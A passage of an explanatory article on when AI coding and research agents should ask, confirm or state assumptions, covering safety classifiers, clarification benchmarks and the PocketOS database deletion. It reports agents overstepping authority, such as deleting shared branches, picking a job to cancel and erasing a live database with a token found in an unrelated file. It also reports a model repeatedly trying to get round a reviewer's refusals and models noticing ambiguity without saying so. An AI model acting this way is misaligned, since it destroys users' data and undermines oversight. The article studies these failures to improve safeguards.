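Real sessions showed a similar pattern, though the evidence is less clear. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, and those who approve commands by hand may do so because they work on more sensitive systems.

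#### Vague instructions

The classifier interprets the user's authorisation narrowly. In one of Anthropic's examples, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work in a code repository). The agent found some on the shared server and tried to delete them, although the user might have meant only the copies on their own computer. Another user said "cancel my job", and the agent tried to delete the job whose name looked like the closest match. Auto mode would block both actions because the agent supplied an important detail itself.

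In these cases, whether auto mode stops depends on both a fixed rule and the wording of the request. It can let a precise request through and stop a vague one. Operator would have stopped before any deletion, even one the user had described exactly, so auto mode interrupts the user less often.

In an early test on 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's staff, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. It also missed 17% of a set of 52 actions in which Claude had gone too far. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classed it as approved by the user. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

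#### Wrong instructions

Auto mode is much less likely to help when an instruction is precise but mistaken. If a user asks the agent to email "customers who have paid" but meant "customers who have not paid", sending the emails matches the request exactly, so the classifier has strong evidence of consent. It may still block the emails under another rule, but not because of the missing word.

The classifier's design makes this harder to fix. Anthropic withholds what Claude writes and most of what its tools return from the classifier, so that neither Claude nor hostile text on a web page can influence it to approve something. This is a sensible precaution, but it also prevents the classifier from checking an invoice that Claude has opened. If the user's message gives 30 April and the invoices give 30 May, only Claude can detect the mismatch.

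If Claude silently changes the date, though, the classifier might catch it, because the email's date would differ from the one the user wrote. This resembles the case of the agent that chose which job to cancel. Auto mode therefore protects users from the agent's guesses better than from their own slips. It also removes most of the points at which a person would have reviewed the action, so noticing those slips depends more on Claude.

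OpenAI has adopted a similar system, called Auto-review, for its coding agent Codex. A second model checks certain commands and can refuse them. A refusal is useful only if the agent accepts it. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, at its highest reasoning setting, tried to get round a refusal in 5% of test runs, nearly always by repeating a similar command, while GPT-6 Astra never did. The code editor Cursor has an equivalent feature that blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews. Only about 7% of chats in that mode are interrupted, because the agent can often find another way to continue.

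### Which stop would catch the mistake?

The main advantage of a fixed stop is that it doesn't depend on the agent having doubts. An agent that is 99.9% sure of its reading will still ask before it sends 400 emails if the rules require it. This matters a lot because models are often overconfident. A fixed stop is also easy to test, because OpenAI can list the actions that need approval and count how often the model asks, whereas nobody can list every instruction that ought to look suspicious.

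But a fixed stop doesn't direct the user's attention to anything, so a plain "Shall I send these?" helps only if the user spots the problem unaided. In the invented example, sending the reminders with a 30% chance of a wrong date loses $600 on average. If the user catches a wrong date as often as Anthropic's testers caught dangerous commands early in a session, which was 17% of the time, the confirmation saves an average of $102. If the user has already clicked through 50 prompts and catches only 5%, it saves $30. These figures are rough, because a wrong date may be easier or harder to spot than a dangerous command.

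Both amounts are still more than the $5 that the question costs, so even a confirmation that people mostly ignore is worthwhile before an expensive and irreversible action. It isn't worthwhile when only $20 is at stake, because it would save about $1 at best and add to the prompts that users learn to click through, which is a reason to keep the list of fixed stops short. Operator's list, which included moving a file, was probably too long, and Claude Code's original default was even longer.

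A stop that the model chooses can be far more useful, because the model can point out the problem when it asks. If the user knows the right date, the stop would prevent nearly all of the $600 loss. As long as the model doesn't raise false alarms, it won't interrupt the user when the instruction is fine. But if the model misses the mistake, it won't ask, and the user gets no sign that anything was left unchecked.

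Either company can combine the two. If Claude or ChatGPT detects the impossible date while writing the emails, it can mention the problem in the confirmation request it has to make anyway. The user then answers one question instead of two, and if the model misses the problem, they still see the draft before it goes out. OpenAI's written policies already let a developer ask for this. For example, a rule for the reminder software might require the agent to show the due date, the number of recipients, one finished email and anything that doesn't match the invoices before it sends the batch.

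## Ambig-SWE: what a coding agent gains by asking

When Claude or ChatGPT stops to ask a question, the interruption is worthwhile only if the answer improves the work. This is convenient to measure in coding, because software tests can show whether the finished code works. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) removed most of the detail from descriptions of software problems, then compared agents that could ask for the missing details with agents that had to guess.

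### Making the issues incomplete

The problems came from SWE-Bench Verified, a set of 500 issues (bug reports and feature requests) from 12 Python projects. People had checked that each issue contained enough information to solve it, and each has tests that a correct solution should pass. Vijayvargiya and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4o rewrite every issue as a short summary, which was meant to let an agent understand the general problem but not solve it.

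They compared three conditions:

- **Full:** The agent had the original issue and the developers' discussion of it, and couldn't ask questions.
- **Hidden:** The agent had only the summary and couldn't ask questions.
- **Interaction:** The agent had the summary and could question a simulated user, played by GPT-4o. This user had the original issue, the discussion and a list of the files that needed changing. If the answer wasn't there, it replied "I don't have that information."

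In the Interaction condition, the agent was told that details were missing and that it should ask for them. The comparison therefore measures how much answers help an agent that has already been told it needs them.

The summaries were also vaguer than many real issues. Vijayvargiya and colleagues found that incomplete issues written by people tend to include more code, error messages and file names than the summaries do. An agent probably has more to gain from asking about one of these summaries than about a typical vague request.

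### One issue from summary to patch

One summary described a method that failed when given bytes (raw data, which Python 3 keeps separate from text), although a similar method could handle both bytes and text. The summary didn't name the method, so Claude Sonnet 4 asked which one failed and requested an example input. The simulated user named `Header.fromstring`. Claude Sonnet 3.5 asked similar questions about the same issue and learned that the user had no specific example, but that the input should contain the full header data as bytes.

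These answers nearly specify the patch (the change to the code). `Header.fromstring` has to accept bytes, perhaps by converting them to text first, and still work with text. Vijayvargiya and colleagues print the questions and answers but not the patches that followed.

An agent that couldn't ask might still have found the method by searching the code and testing each candidate with bytes. With the answer, the agent that did ask could skip this search and was less likely to fix the wrong method.

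Other questions were less useful. For an issue about a class called `InheritDocstrings`, Llama 3.1 asked whether there were any known workarounds, and the user didn't know. Claude Haiku 3.5 asked where the class was, which it could have looked up.

### What the answers were worth

Every model solved significantly more issues when it could ask than when it had to guess, though still fewer than when it was given the full issue. The largest relative improvement was 74%. At that rate, a model that solved 20 out of 100 issues by guessing would solve about 35 if it could ask.

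| Model | Issues solved in the Interaction condition | As a share of its success with full issues | Average questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 62% | 89% | 4.0 |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 55% | – | 6.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 40% | up to 80% | 3.8 |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 28% | up to 80% | 3.5 |
| Deepseek-v2 | 7% | 59% | 4.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 5% | 54% | 2.6 |

The success rates in the first column combine two figures that Vijayvargiya and colleagues report separately, one for issues where the agent learned which files to change and one for issues where it didn't. They also report rates of 46% for Qwen 3 Coder and 41.8% for Claude Sonnet 4, which don't fit that breakdown, so the top two rows are uncertain.

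Qwen 3 Coder asked the most questions but didn't always use the answers. It did slightly worse when the user told it which files to change, apparently because it searched the code for them anyway. The Claude Sonnet models explored the code first and asked about what they couldn't find. But Sonnet 4's average number of steps rose from 65 to 75 when it asked questions.

These issues are public, so some models may have seen the solutions in training. That would help them guess, and the experiment would then understate how much answers help with unfamiliar code.

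### Telling complete issues from incomplete ones

In a second experiment, Vijayvargiya and colleagues gave each agent either a full issue or a summary and let it decide whether to ask. A neutral instruction told it to ask if anything was unclear, while a stronger one said that its success depended on having all the details. The table shows how often each model asked within its first three turns:

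| Model | Neutral: incomplete issues | Neutral: complete issues | Strong: incomplete issues | Strong: complete issues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 56% | 8% | 82% | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 19% | 0% | 90% | 36% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 3% | 0% | 34% | 6% |
| Deepseek-v2 | 69% | 30% | 6% | 4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 43% | 46% | 94% | 93% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Qwen 3 Coder did better with answers when it had to ask, but it never asked by choice, so in practice it would gain nothing. The strong instruction made Llama ask about almost everything. Only Claude Sonnet 4 asked about most incomplete issues and few complete ones.

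The test should have been easy, because the summaries were short and abstract while the originals were full of technical detail. A model that can't tell them apart seems unlikely to notice a missing "not" in a request that otherwise looks complete.

All six models are now old. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 in May 2025 and has released several generations of models since.

### HiL-Bench: newer models and harder gaps

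*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) tested models from early 2026 on 300 coding and database tasks. People edited each task to include three to five "blockers", which an agent couldn't resolve by searching or guessing. Of the blockers, 42% were missing details, 36% were ambiguous requests and 22% were contradictions. One task asked for statistics about schools in northern California but named schools in the south, an apparent mistake much like 31 April.

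Agents often discover a blocker only after they start work. Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 61% of the blockers when it could open the databases, but only 11% when it could just read the database requests. The drop was smallest for contradictions, because the request often contains both halves of a contradiction. An agent can therefore raise many apparent mistakes before building on them.

The next table shows how often each model solved a task at least once in three attempts:

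| Model | Database tasks, all information given | Database tasks, must ask | Coding tasks, all information given | Coding tasks, must ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86% | 5% | 67% | 2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86% | 17% | 67% | 1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89% | 35% | 85% | 5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91% | 39% | 69% | 9% |

These drops are much larger than in Ambig-SWE, partly because an agent has to resolve every blocker to pass. An agent with a 60% chance of asking about each of four blockers would resolve all four only 13% of the time. Trinh and colleagues also kept only tasks that models almost never passed without asking. Their results show how badly agents do when they fail to ask about something essential, but not how often that happens in ordinary work.

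To discourage agents from asking about everything, Trinh and colleagues use a score called Ask-F1. It combines recall, the share of blockers the agent asks about, with precision, the share of its questions that concern a blocker:

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

An agent that asks 50 questions to resolve four of five blockers has 80% recall but 8% precision, for a score of 14.5%. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 57.5% on database tasks and 29.9% on coding tasks. It sometimes recognised in its reasoning that it was stuck but submitted its work without asking.

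Newer models do much better. On Scale Labs' HiL-Bench leaderboard, Muse Wonder 1.0 is first with a score of 79.67, followed by MuseSpark 1.3 with 66.89 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with 65.32. All three scores are higher than any of the earlier models' Ask-F1 scores or their success rates when they had to ask.

### Teaching a model when to ask

Trinh and colleagues also trained a smaller model, Qwen3 32B, to ask better questions. It gained 0.3 points for each question about a blocker and lost 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one. It also earned a reward at the end for the share of blockers it had found. Leaving out that final reward, a question is worthwhile if it has more than a 25% chance of being relevant, which is LookOut's threshold with a = 0.3 and b = 0.1. Training on database tasks improved the model's questions on coding tasks, and vice versa, so it seems to have learned something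 general about when to ask.

#### Scoring a question by its answer

HiL-Bench's rewards require a list of the blockers in each task. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, needed only the correct final answer and a label showing whether the request was ambiguous. Their method, CIGAsk, scores a question by how much the user's reply raises the probability of the correct answer, y\*:

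score = log [ P(y\* | conversation with the reply) / P(y\* | conversation without the reply) ]

Suppose someone asks for a company's operating loss carryforward, and the table has one figure for 2018 and another for 2019. Without knowing the year, a model might give the correct figure a probability of 0.5. If the agent asks which year and the reply raises this probability to nearly 1, the score is about log 2, or 0.69. A reply that leaves the probability unchanged scores zero, and a misleading reply that lowers it scores below zero.

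A frozen copy of the model calculates these probabilities. If the model being trained scored its own questions, the standard would shift as it learned.

The model learns what to ask from this score, but the score can't reward questions the model never tries. Li and colleagues therefore add 0.3 points if the model asks about an ambiguous request. They subtract 0.3 if it fails to ask about an ambiguous request or asks about a clear one. They add nothing if it answers a clear request without asking.

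On a test about financial tables, the trained 7-billion-parameter model asked for clarification on 87.3% of ambiguous requests and 26.0% of clear ones. Before this training, it never asked. Only about 16% of the requests in that dataset are ambiguous, so even a fairly low rate of needless questions becomes a burden. Out of 1,000 requests, the model would ask about 140 of the 160 ambiguous ones and 218 of the 840 clear ones, so roughly three fifths of its questions would be unnecessary.

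#### Information gain in customer service

Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, used a similar score on τ-Bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks for retailers and airlines. They trained a separate model to decide, after each of the agent's actions, whether to ask the customer a question. The model's reward was the increase in the log-probability of the customer's true goal, averaged over the tokens that describe the goal.

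During training, the simulated customer gave information only when the model asked specific, relevant questions. Otherwise, the model could have earned rewards by asking for more details every time.

Across five agents, the method raised the success rate by 3.7% and added only 0.3 steps on average. In a separate comparison of training methods, agents solved 15.4% of tasks without asking questions. An untrained questioner asked about four questions per task and lowered success to 14.9%, while the trained one asked 1.3 and raised it to 17.8%. When Deng and colleagues instead rewarded questions that another language model judged to be good, success fell to 13.2%, lower than with no questions at all.

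*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, by Matsnev, describes a method that needs no training. At each step, the model separately scores its confidence in the next action and its doubt about the request. The agent asks only if its doubt about the request is high enough. Separating the scores is useful because an agent may be unsure of an action when the task is merely difficult, and a question to the user won't help then.

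#### CLEAT: does the question improve the result?

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CLEAT*, point out that an informative answer isn't always useful. An agent that has to guess the result of a coin toss could ask about the coin or about an unrelated roll of a die. The answer about the die would give more information, because a die has six possible results instead of two, but the agent would still guess the coin correctly only half the time.

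CLEAT measures a question's usefulness directly. Huang and colleagues run the agent several times from the same point in a task with the question and several times without it, and the difference in average results is the question's value. They train a small controller to predict this value, and it asks a question only if the prediction is above zero. They keep updating the controller while the agent learns, because a better agent may no longer need the answer.

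Qwen3-4B, a small model, was trained with CLEAT and then tested on IN3, a set of vague and clear instructions. It asked about 85.6% of the vague ones. Across the whole set, it made the right choice 83.95% of the time, either asking about a vague instruction or carrying out a clear one without asking. The same model without this training made the right choice 65.74% of the time.

Both figures are needed because an agent that asks about everything would score 100% on the first, while the overall figure also counts needless questions. The overall figure is an average over vague and clear instructions and is below 85.6%, so CLEAT must have asked needlessly about more than 16% of the clear ones.

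How much more depends on the share of instructions that were clear. If half were clear, the rate would be about 18%. If only a tenth were clear, it would be about 31%, and an agent that always asked would score 90% overall, beating CLEAT. Separate rates for vague and clear instructions, like the ones Li and colleagues report, are easier to interpret.

### Simulated users make asking look better

The simulated users in these experiments had the relevant facts, answered immediately and didn't mind being interrupted. Vijayvargiya and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated users may be more cooperative than real people.

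Zhou (2026), in *From Questions to Decisions*, measured part of the difference between real and simulated users. In 79 sessions, 19 people worked with agents on planning tasks such as scheduling drivers or assigning nurses. When an agent proposed an incorrect plan, 43% of people's replies left out the fact that would have corrected it, compared with 7% of a simulated user's replies. If a reply helps only when it contains that fact, real people's replies would provide about three fifths of the benefit of the simulated user's.

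Some other tests are even more generous to agents that ask. To estimate the effect of asking, *AM-Bench* (2026) gives any run that contains a relevant question the agent's average result on the complete instruction, which assumes that even a poor question gets a perfect answer. *Ambig-DS* (2026), which tests data-science agents, doesn't count time spent consulting the simulated user towards the time limit. The replies in *ClarEval* (2026) are more realistic, because its scripted users give partial answers and sometimes introduce new ambiguities.

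Few experiments penalize an agent for taking up the user's attention. HiL-Bench's training penalty applies only to irrelevant or repeated questions, so a useful question incurs no penalty no matter when it interrupts someone. Dong and colleagues' value-of-information method subtracts a penalty for every question. CLEAT can do this too, but its penalty is zero unless the test specifies one. *When Should the Agent Speak?*, An's survey of research on interruptions, finds that recent work on agents accounts for the burden of interruptions only in fragments, although researchers studied it rigorously between 1999 and 2017.

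A modest cost for each question could change the conclusion. Suppose each of Claude Sonnet 4's four questions costs the user $5, and the answers raise the chance of a correct patch by 20 percentage points. Asking is then worthwhile only if a correct patch is worth more than $100. The agent could reduce the cost by asking all four questions in one message.

Ambig-SWE also grades only the finished code. An agent that guesses and tells the user what it assumed gets the same score as one that guesses silently, even though stated assumptions are much easier for the user to correct.

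### Late answers still help with code

Gulati and colleagues varied when the missing information arrived, including on coding tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor to the set used in Ambig-SWE. The table shows how often agents succeeded at least once in three attempts:

| What was missing | Answer after 10% of expected steps | After 50% | After 90% | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The goal | 86% | 67% | 71% | 46% |
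| A rule or limit | 81% | 74% | 68% | 56% |
| Which data to use | 100% | 79% | 75% | 63% |

The test used only 18 task versions, so small differences mean little. But even a very late answer was better than none, whereas in the tool-use tasks an answer about the goal no longer helped by the 70% mark. This is probably because an agent can rewrite code. It still has to discard some work, an average of 0.7 actions with the earliest answers and 10.4 with the latest. A coding agent can therefore explore before it asks, as the Claude Sonnet models did, and still benefit from the answer.

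### Questions about mistakes

Most of these experiments test missing details. HiL-Bench includes contradictions, but its main scores combine them with the other blockers. *XYBench* (Wiggers, 2026) describes a test made up entirely of requests based on misconceptions. In one example, someone whose frosting slips off their cupcakes asks how to thicken it, when they should have let the cupcakes cool first. An assistant can often correct such a misconception from general knowledge, but it can't work out from general knowledge which date a user meant by "31 April".

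Huang and colleagues also tested CLEAT on questions with false premises. It got the user to correct every false premise in about 51% of tasks, compared with 41% for the untrained model. In one task, the simulated user asked which of two phrases had its adjectives in the right order, and wrongly said that the order depends on word length. CLEAT questioned this rule, the user accepted the correction, and the agent chose the right phrase. Agents trained with two other methods also asked for clarification, but didn't resolve the false rule and followed it to the wrong answer.

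## UNDERSPEC-DR: research agents that state an assumption and carry on

Ambig-SWE gave agents no credit for telling the user what they had assumed. Flag-and-proceed should work better for research reports, because somebody usually reads a report before acting on it. A deep research agent answers a question by running a series of searches, reading the results and writing a long answer, usually with citations. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* uses a method called UNDERSPEC-DR to test what these agents do when the question leaves something out. UNDERSPEC-DR is the closest existing test of flag-and-proceed, but it is incomplete because nobody can correct the assumptions an agent states.

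### What people leave out

Three junior researchers used an agent called DR Tulu for their own work over two weeks. When an answer disappointed them, they rewrote the query and tried again until they were satisfied. In 176 pairs of first and final queries, the final one contained information that the first had lacked:

- **Scope**, such as a time period, place or population (45% of pairs)
- **Terminology**, meaning the exact technical term or name (37%)
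- **Preferences**, such as criteria for a comparison or the format of the answer (33%)

Some pairs lacked more than one of these. The figures come from three people and from queries that had already failed, so they don't show how often ordinary queries are incomplete.

UNDERSPEC-DR then used GPT-5.4 mini to remove the same kinds of detail from queries in three existing benchmarks, with the results checked by hand. Of the 1,922 altered queries, some lacked one kind of detail and others lacked all three. To test whether the alterations were realistic, the study made similar ones to the junior researchers' final queries and asked GPT-4o to distinguish these from the first queries people had actually written. GPT-4o was right 58% and 54% of the time in two attempts, little better than guessing.

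DR Tulu, Tongyi DeepResearch and GPT-5.4 with DR Tulu's search tools answered both the complete and the altered queries. Gemini 3.1 Pro graded every answer against the complete query, including details the agent had never seen.

### A well-sourced answer to a different question

These are the average scores, out of 1, on the ResearchQA benchmark:

| Agent | Complete query | Preferences removed | Scope removed | Terms made vague | All three |
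|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DR Tulu | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.29 |
| GPT-5.4 with tools | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.45 | 0.22 |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.33 |

The columns cover different sets of queries because some queries lacked certain kinds of detail. On the other two benchmarks, removing every kind of detail lowered the agents' scores by 26% to 53%.

Removing all the details hardly changed the share of cited documents that supported the agents' claims. It went from 50.5% to 50.9% for DR Tulu and from 70.9% to 68.8% for GPT-5.4, a fall that wasn't statistically significant. Tongyi's answers don't include citations. A reader who checks the sources may find nothing unusual in a report that answers the wrong question.

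One query was about inhaled tranexamic acid, a drug that reduces bleeding, for patients who bleed after having their tonsils out. DR Tulu scored 0.83 on the full query. When the query didn't mention surgery, it wrote mostly about patients who cough up blood, and its score halved. A doctor would notice that mistake immediately, but might not notice that a report covered the wrong years or age group.

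Some omissions did no harm. When a query about methotrexate for moderate-to-severe eczema omitted the severity, DR Tulu still covered severe cases and kept its perfect score.

### Ask, Assume or Unaware

The authors labelled each response Ask (the agent asked the user instead of answering), Assume (it stated an assumption and carried on) or Unaware (it showed no sign of having noticed a gap). These are the shares for the queries that had lost all three kinds of detail:

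| Benchmark | Agent | Ask | Assume | Unaware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResearchQA | DR Tulu | 0.2% | 12.6% | 87.2% |
| | GPT-5.4 with tools | 18.1% | 7.6% | 74.3% |
| | Tongyi DeepResearch | 1.2% | 6.0% | 92.8% |
| ScholarQA-Bench | DR Tulu | 1.0% | 12.9% | 86.1% |
| | GPT-5.4 with tools | 12.9% | 13.9% | 73.1% |
| | Tongyi DeepResearch | 0.5% | 15.5% | 84.0% |
| DeepResearch Bench | DR Tulu | 1.0% | 51.0% | 48.0% |
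| | GPT-5.4 with tools | 12.6% | 32.6% | 54.7% |
| | Tongyi DeepResearch | 2.0% | 18.0% | 80.0% |

DR Tulu's 51% may include assumptions that had nothing to do with the missing details, since it also stated assumptions on 38% of DeepResearch Bench queries that had lost only their preferences. The shares for complete queries would help to settle this, but the authors classified only the responses to altered ones.

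GPT-5.4 mini assigned the categories, and its labels agreed almost perfectly with human labels on a sample of about 192 responses. Its labels were based on the agent's reasoning as well as its final answer, so a run could count as Assume even if the assumption never appeared in the report the user sees.

### Noticing a problem without mentioning it

"Unaware" may also be the wrong word for some of these runs, since an agent can notice a gap and not mention it. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) tested ten older models on 1,000 factual questions. Of these, 575 were ambiguous, such as "Who played Annie?", which has a different answer for each film version. When they asked GPT-4.1 whether each question was ambiguous, it recognised 75.5% of the ambiguous ones. When they gave it the questions to answer, it asked for clarification on 0.3% of them. No model asked about more than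 4.9%.

This may overstate how well the models detect ambiguity. GPT-4.1 also called about 52% of the clear questions ambiguous, so its results partly reflect a tendency to call any question ambiguous. Su and Cardie had no category for answers that state an assumption, so an answer that specified the 1982 film would have counted as an ordinary answer.

Most models asked even less often when given relevant Wikipedia passages, probably because a passage that answers one version of the question makes the question look settled. This could be a particular problem for research agents, which spend most of their time reading such passages.

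Xu, Lin and Ma (2026), in *Text-to-SQL Models Make Choices Without Saying So*, directly tested whether newer models state their assumptions when turning questions into database queries. Suppose two films each cost $6 to rent, one for two days and the other for six. The "average rental price per day" is $2.00 if you average the two daily prices, but $1.50 if you divide the average price by the average number of days. The researchers prompted the models to state any important assumption and provide the alternative calculation.

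Even so, the four models (Anthropic's Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 4.5, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna and Sol) mentioned that there was a choice in only 38% to 70% of 204 tests. When asked directly for a calculation they had left out, they got it right 72% to 94% of the time. They almost never raised the choice when the wording had already settled it. A flag from one of these models is therefore worth taking seriously, but a missing flag is little evidence that there was no choice to make.

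### Why the flagged reports scored worse

In UNDERSPEC-DR, Assume runs lost more quality than Unaware runs in three of the four conditions. This may not count against flag-and-proceed, because the agents decided for themselves when to state an assumption, and UNDERSPEC-DR suggests they may have done so mainly when the query was harder to interpret. For example, an agent has little reason to flag a missing word like "severe" if its answer will cover severe cases anyway.

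Suppose 100 queries each have a small gap that lowers the report's score by 0.1 points, and another 100 each have a serious gap that lowers it by 0.5 points, whether or not the agent flags the gap. The agent flags 10 of the small gaps and 60 of the serious ones. The flagged reports then lose 0.44 points on average and the others lose 0.22, even though flagging had no effect on the scores.

The two groups also had different mixes of tasks. Going by the shares in the table, DeepResearch Bench supplied nearly three in ten of the Assume runs on the vaguest queries, but fewer than one in ten of the Unaware runs.

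The study can't rule out that stating an assumption makes a report worse. An agent that commits to one interpretation might research only that one, while a less focused agent might cover the right one by accident.

The scores also leave out the main benefit of a flag, which is that the user can correct the assumption. One query asked how temperature affects the nets that the fungus *Duddingtonia flagrans* uses to trap its prey. When the name was replaced with "a fungus", DR Tulu wrote that it was interpreting the question in terms of two kinds of fungi, and its score fell from 0.75 to 0.25. A user who read that could have replied with the species name. In the LookOut comparison, f is the chance that somebody reads the flag in time, and UNDERSPEC-DR in effect sets it to zero. A run that ended in a question would score even lower, because it would contain almost nothing for the grader to reward.

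### An experiment that would separate the effects

To test whether stating an assumption changes the quality of the research, researchers can't let the agent choose when to state one. They could run the same agent many times on each vague query and randomly tell it either to state its assumptions or to leave them out. They would delete the stated assumptions before grading, so that the grader compared only the research. Both groups of runs would cover the same queries, so neither would have harder ones.

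To measure how much a flag helps readers, researchers would need to test the same report with and without it. Each participant would receive a description of what they needed to know and a report based on a vaguer query. For half of them, the report would state the agent's assumption at the top. Participants could accept the report or ask for a correction, and the researchers would grade the final version and record how long it took. Some of the assumptions should be correct, so that the study also measures the time readers spend on flags that prevent no errors. Another group could use an agent that asked its question before starting, which would show whether the answer was worth the interruption.

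### Do readers notice?

In an experiment similar to the one with readers, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (*Is That Clear?*, 2026) gave 180 people a list of requirements and an AI answer of about 200 words, which sometimes violated a requirement. For example, the user needed a smart lock installed within a week, but the answer recommended one that would take two weeks to arrive. The requirements stayed on the screen throughout. When participants received the answer directly, they pointed out the problem in 38% of the faulty answers, and later said they had noticed it in 50%.

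A label such as "I assumed that two weeks is acceptable" might have raised these figures, but research reports are much longer than 200 words, which might lower them. If readers of DR Tulu's vaguest ResearchQA reports caught the wrong assumption 38% of the time and then supplied everything missing, the average score would rise from 0.29 to 0.48. This estimate is probably too generous, because some readers would have noticed the problem without a flag, as the junior researchers did.

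Asking first has a drawback too. Other participants answered two questions about their preferences before they saw the answer. They spent 55 seconds reviewing it instead of 81, and accepted 52% of the faulty answers unchanged, compared with 39%. Zheng and colleagues think the questions may have made people feel that the assistant had already dealt with those parts of the task. So an agent that asks a question should still state its other assumptions.

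The position of a flag probably matters. In *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026) used webcams to track where people looked while they read chatbot answers. Readers concentrated on the early part, especially in long answers, and some barely read the answer. An assumption that could make the whole report useless if wrong therefore belongs at the top.

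Listing every assumption there would be a mistake. In *Supporting Industrial Test-Failure Analysis with LLM-Based Systems* (2026), engineers found parts of AI-written reports too long, and the assumptions were among the sections that could be hidden at first. A full list could be long, since *AssumptionMiner* (Wu, 2026) found an average of 3.8 unstated assumptions in the code for each of 180 short programming tasks, and a research report involves many more decisions. The agent should start with the one or two assumptions that would change the conclusion and leave the rest for later.

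### Making assumptions easier to correct

An agent can also show its assumptions before it does the work. Kumar, Dutta and colleagues (2026), in *Plans Work in Mysterious Ways*, built a spreadsheet agent that asks its questions once. If the user skips a question whose answer matters, the agent makes an assumption and includes it in a plan of at most seven sentences. The user can edit this plan before the spreadsheet changes. The 24 participants preferred this to an agent that started immediately, and they made fewer changes afterwards, but their finished spreadsheets weren't noticeably different.

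A plan helps only if the user reads it carefully. In *Decision-Oriented Programming with Aporia* (Kasibatla, Pierce and colleagues, 2026), 14 programmers added features to a program and then described from memory what their code did. After working with Claude Code, which wrote a plan for them to approve, they were wrong about 12.1% of the rules they described. The figure was 4.7% with Aporia, a tool that asks about each decision separately and keeps the answers in a list. One participant realised during the survey that they hadn't been careful enough when approving the plan. Aporia also writes tests for each decision, so the list may not explain the whole difference.

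When there are only two plausible readings, the agent can answer both. Xu and colleagues found in simulation that this took 35 to 41 fewer user turns per 100 requests than asking which one the user meant. Answering both works well for database queries, which take seconds to run. A research agent would have to do much of its work twice, so showing the user a short plan first would usually be better.

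Finished work is easiest to correct when the agent can redo just part of it. Wu's tool links each assumption to the lines of code that depend on it, so a programmer can change one assumption and regenerate only those lines. This would be harder for a research report, because a different time period or population could change every search the agent made.

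## The PocketOS deletion and the case for actions that can be undone

A wrong assumption in a research report does no harm until somebody relies on it. On Friday 24 April 2026, a coding agent made a wrong assumption and deleted PocketOS's live database in nine seconds. PocketOS is a small company whose software car rental firms use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles.

Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, described the deletion the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, a long post on X. Mahmoud Abdelwahab of Railway, which hosted the database, gave the host's account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*.

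### From a login problem to a deleted database

The agent was Cursor's, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. By Crane's account, it was doing a routine job in staging, a copy of the system where developers test changes. Some login details didn't match, and the agent decided to fix this by deleting a volume, the storage that holds a database on Railway. It needed a token, which works like a password for programs, and found one in a file unrelated to the job. Crane had created this token to add and remove web domains, and says he didn't know it could also delete volumes.

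The agent guessed that deleting a staging volume would affect only staging, but the volume held PocketOS's live data. A volume deleted through Railway's website stayed recoverable for 48 hours. The agent instead used Railway's API, the interface for programs, which deleted the volume immediately without asking for confirmation.

The two accounts disagree about the token and the backups. Crane wrote that every Railway token had unlimited access, while Abdelwahab said that narrower ones existed but Railway's setup process didn't make the choice obvious. Crane also believed that the deletion had destroyed the recent backups, because Railway stored them in the same volume, so he restored a three-month-old copy. According to Abdelwahab, the deletion only made the backups look unavailable, and Railway keeps another set offsite in case of disasters. Railway then recovered the whole database. On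 30 April, *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026) reported that both sides said the data was back.

The staging job, the login problem and the agent's stated reasons rest on Crane's word alone.

### What the agent's explanation could repair

Crane's instruction contained no mistake. Nobody had asked the agent to delete anything. The agent came up with the deletion itself, and its own false assumption made the deletion look safe.

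When Crane asked the agent why it had done this, it wrote that it had guessed instead of verifying, and that it "should have asked you first or found a non-destructive solution". Crane called this a confession. It helped him identify which guess had gone wrong, but it is weaker evidence of why the agent acted, because a language model asked to explain an earlier action may just write a plausible story that fits the transcript.

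PocketOS got its data back because Railway still had a copy; the explanation didn't help restore it. The recovery came too late for Saturday morning, when people arrived to collect their cars and the rental firms had no record of them. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

Asking first might not have saved the database either. If the agent had asked "May I delete the staging volume to fix the login problem?", it would have passed its false belief on to Crane, who might well have said yes. It would have done better to check which environments used the volume, or to name the live services attached to it when asking.

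### A request to wait that the agent lost

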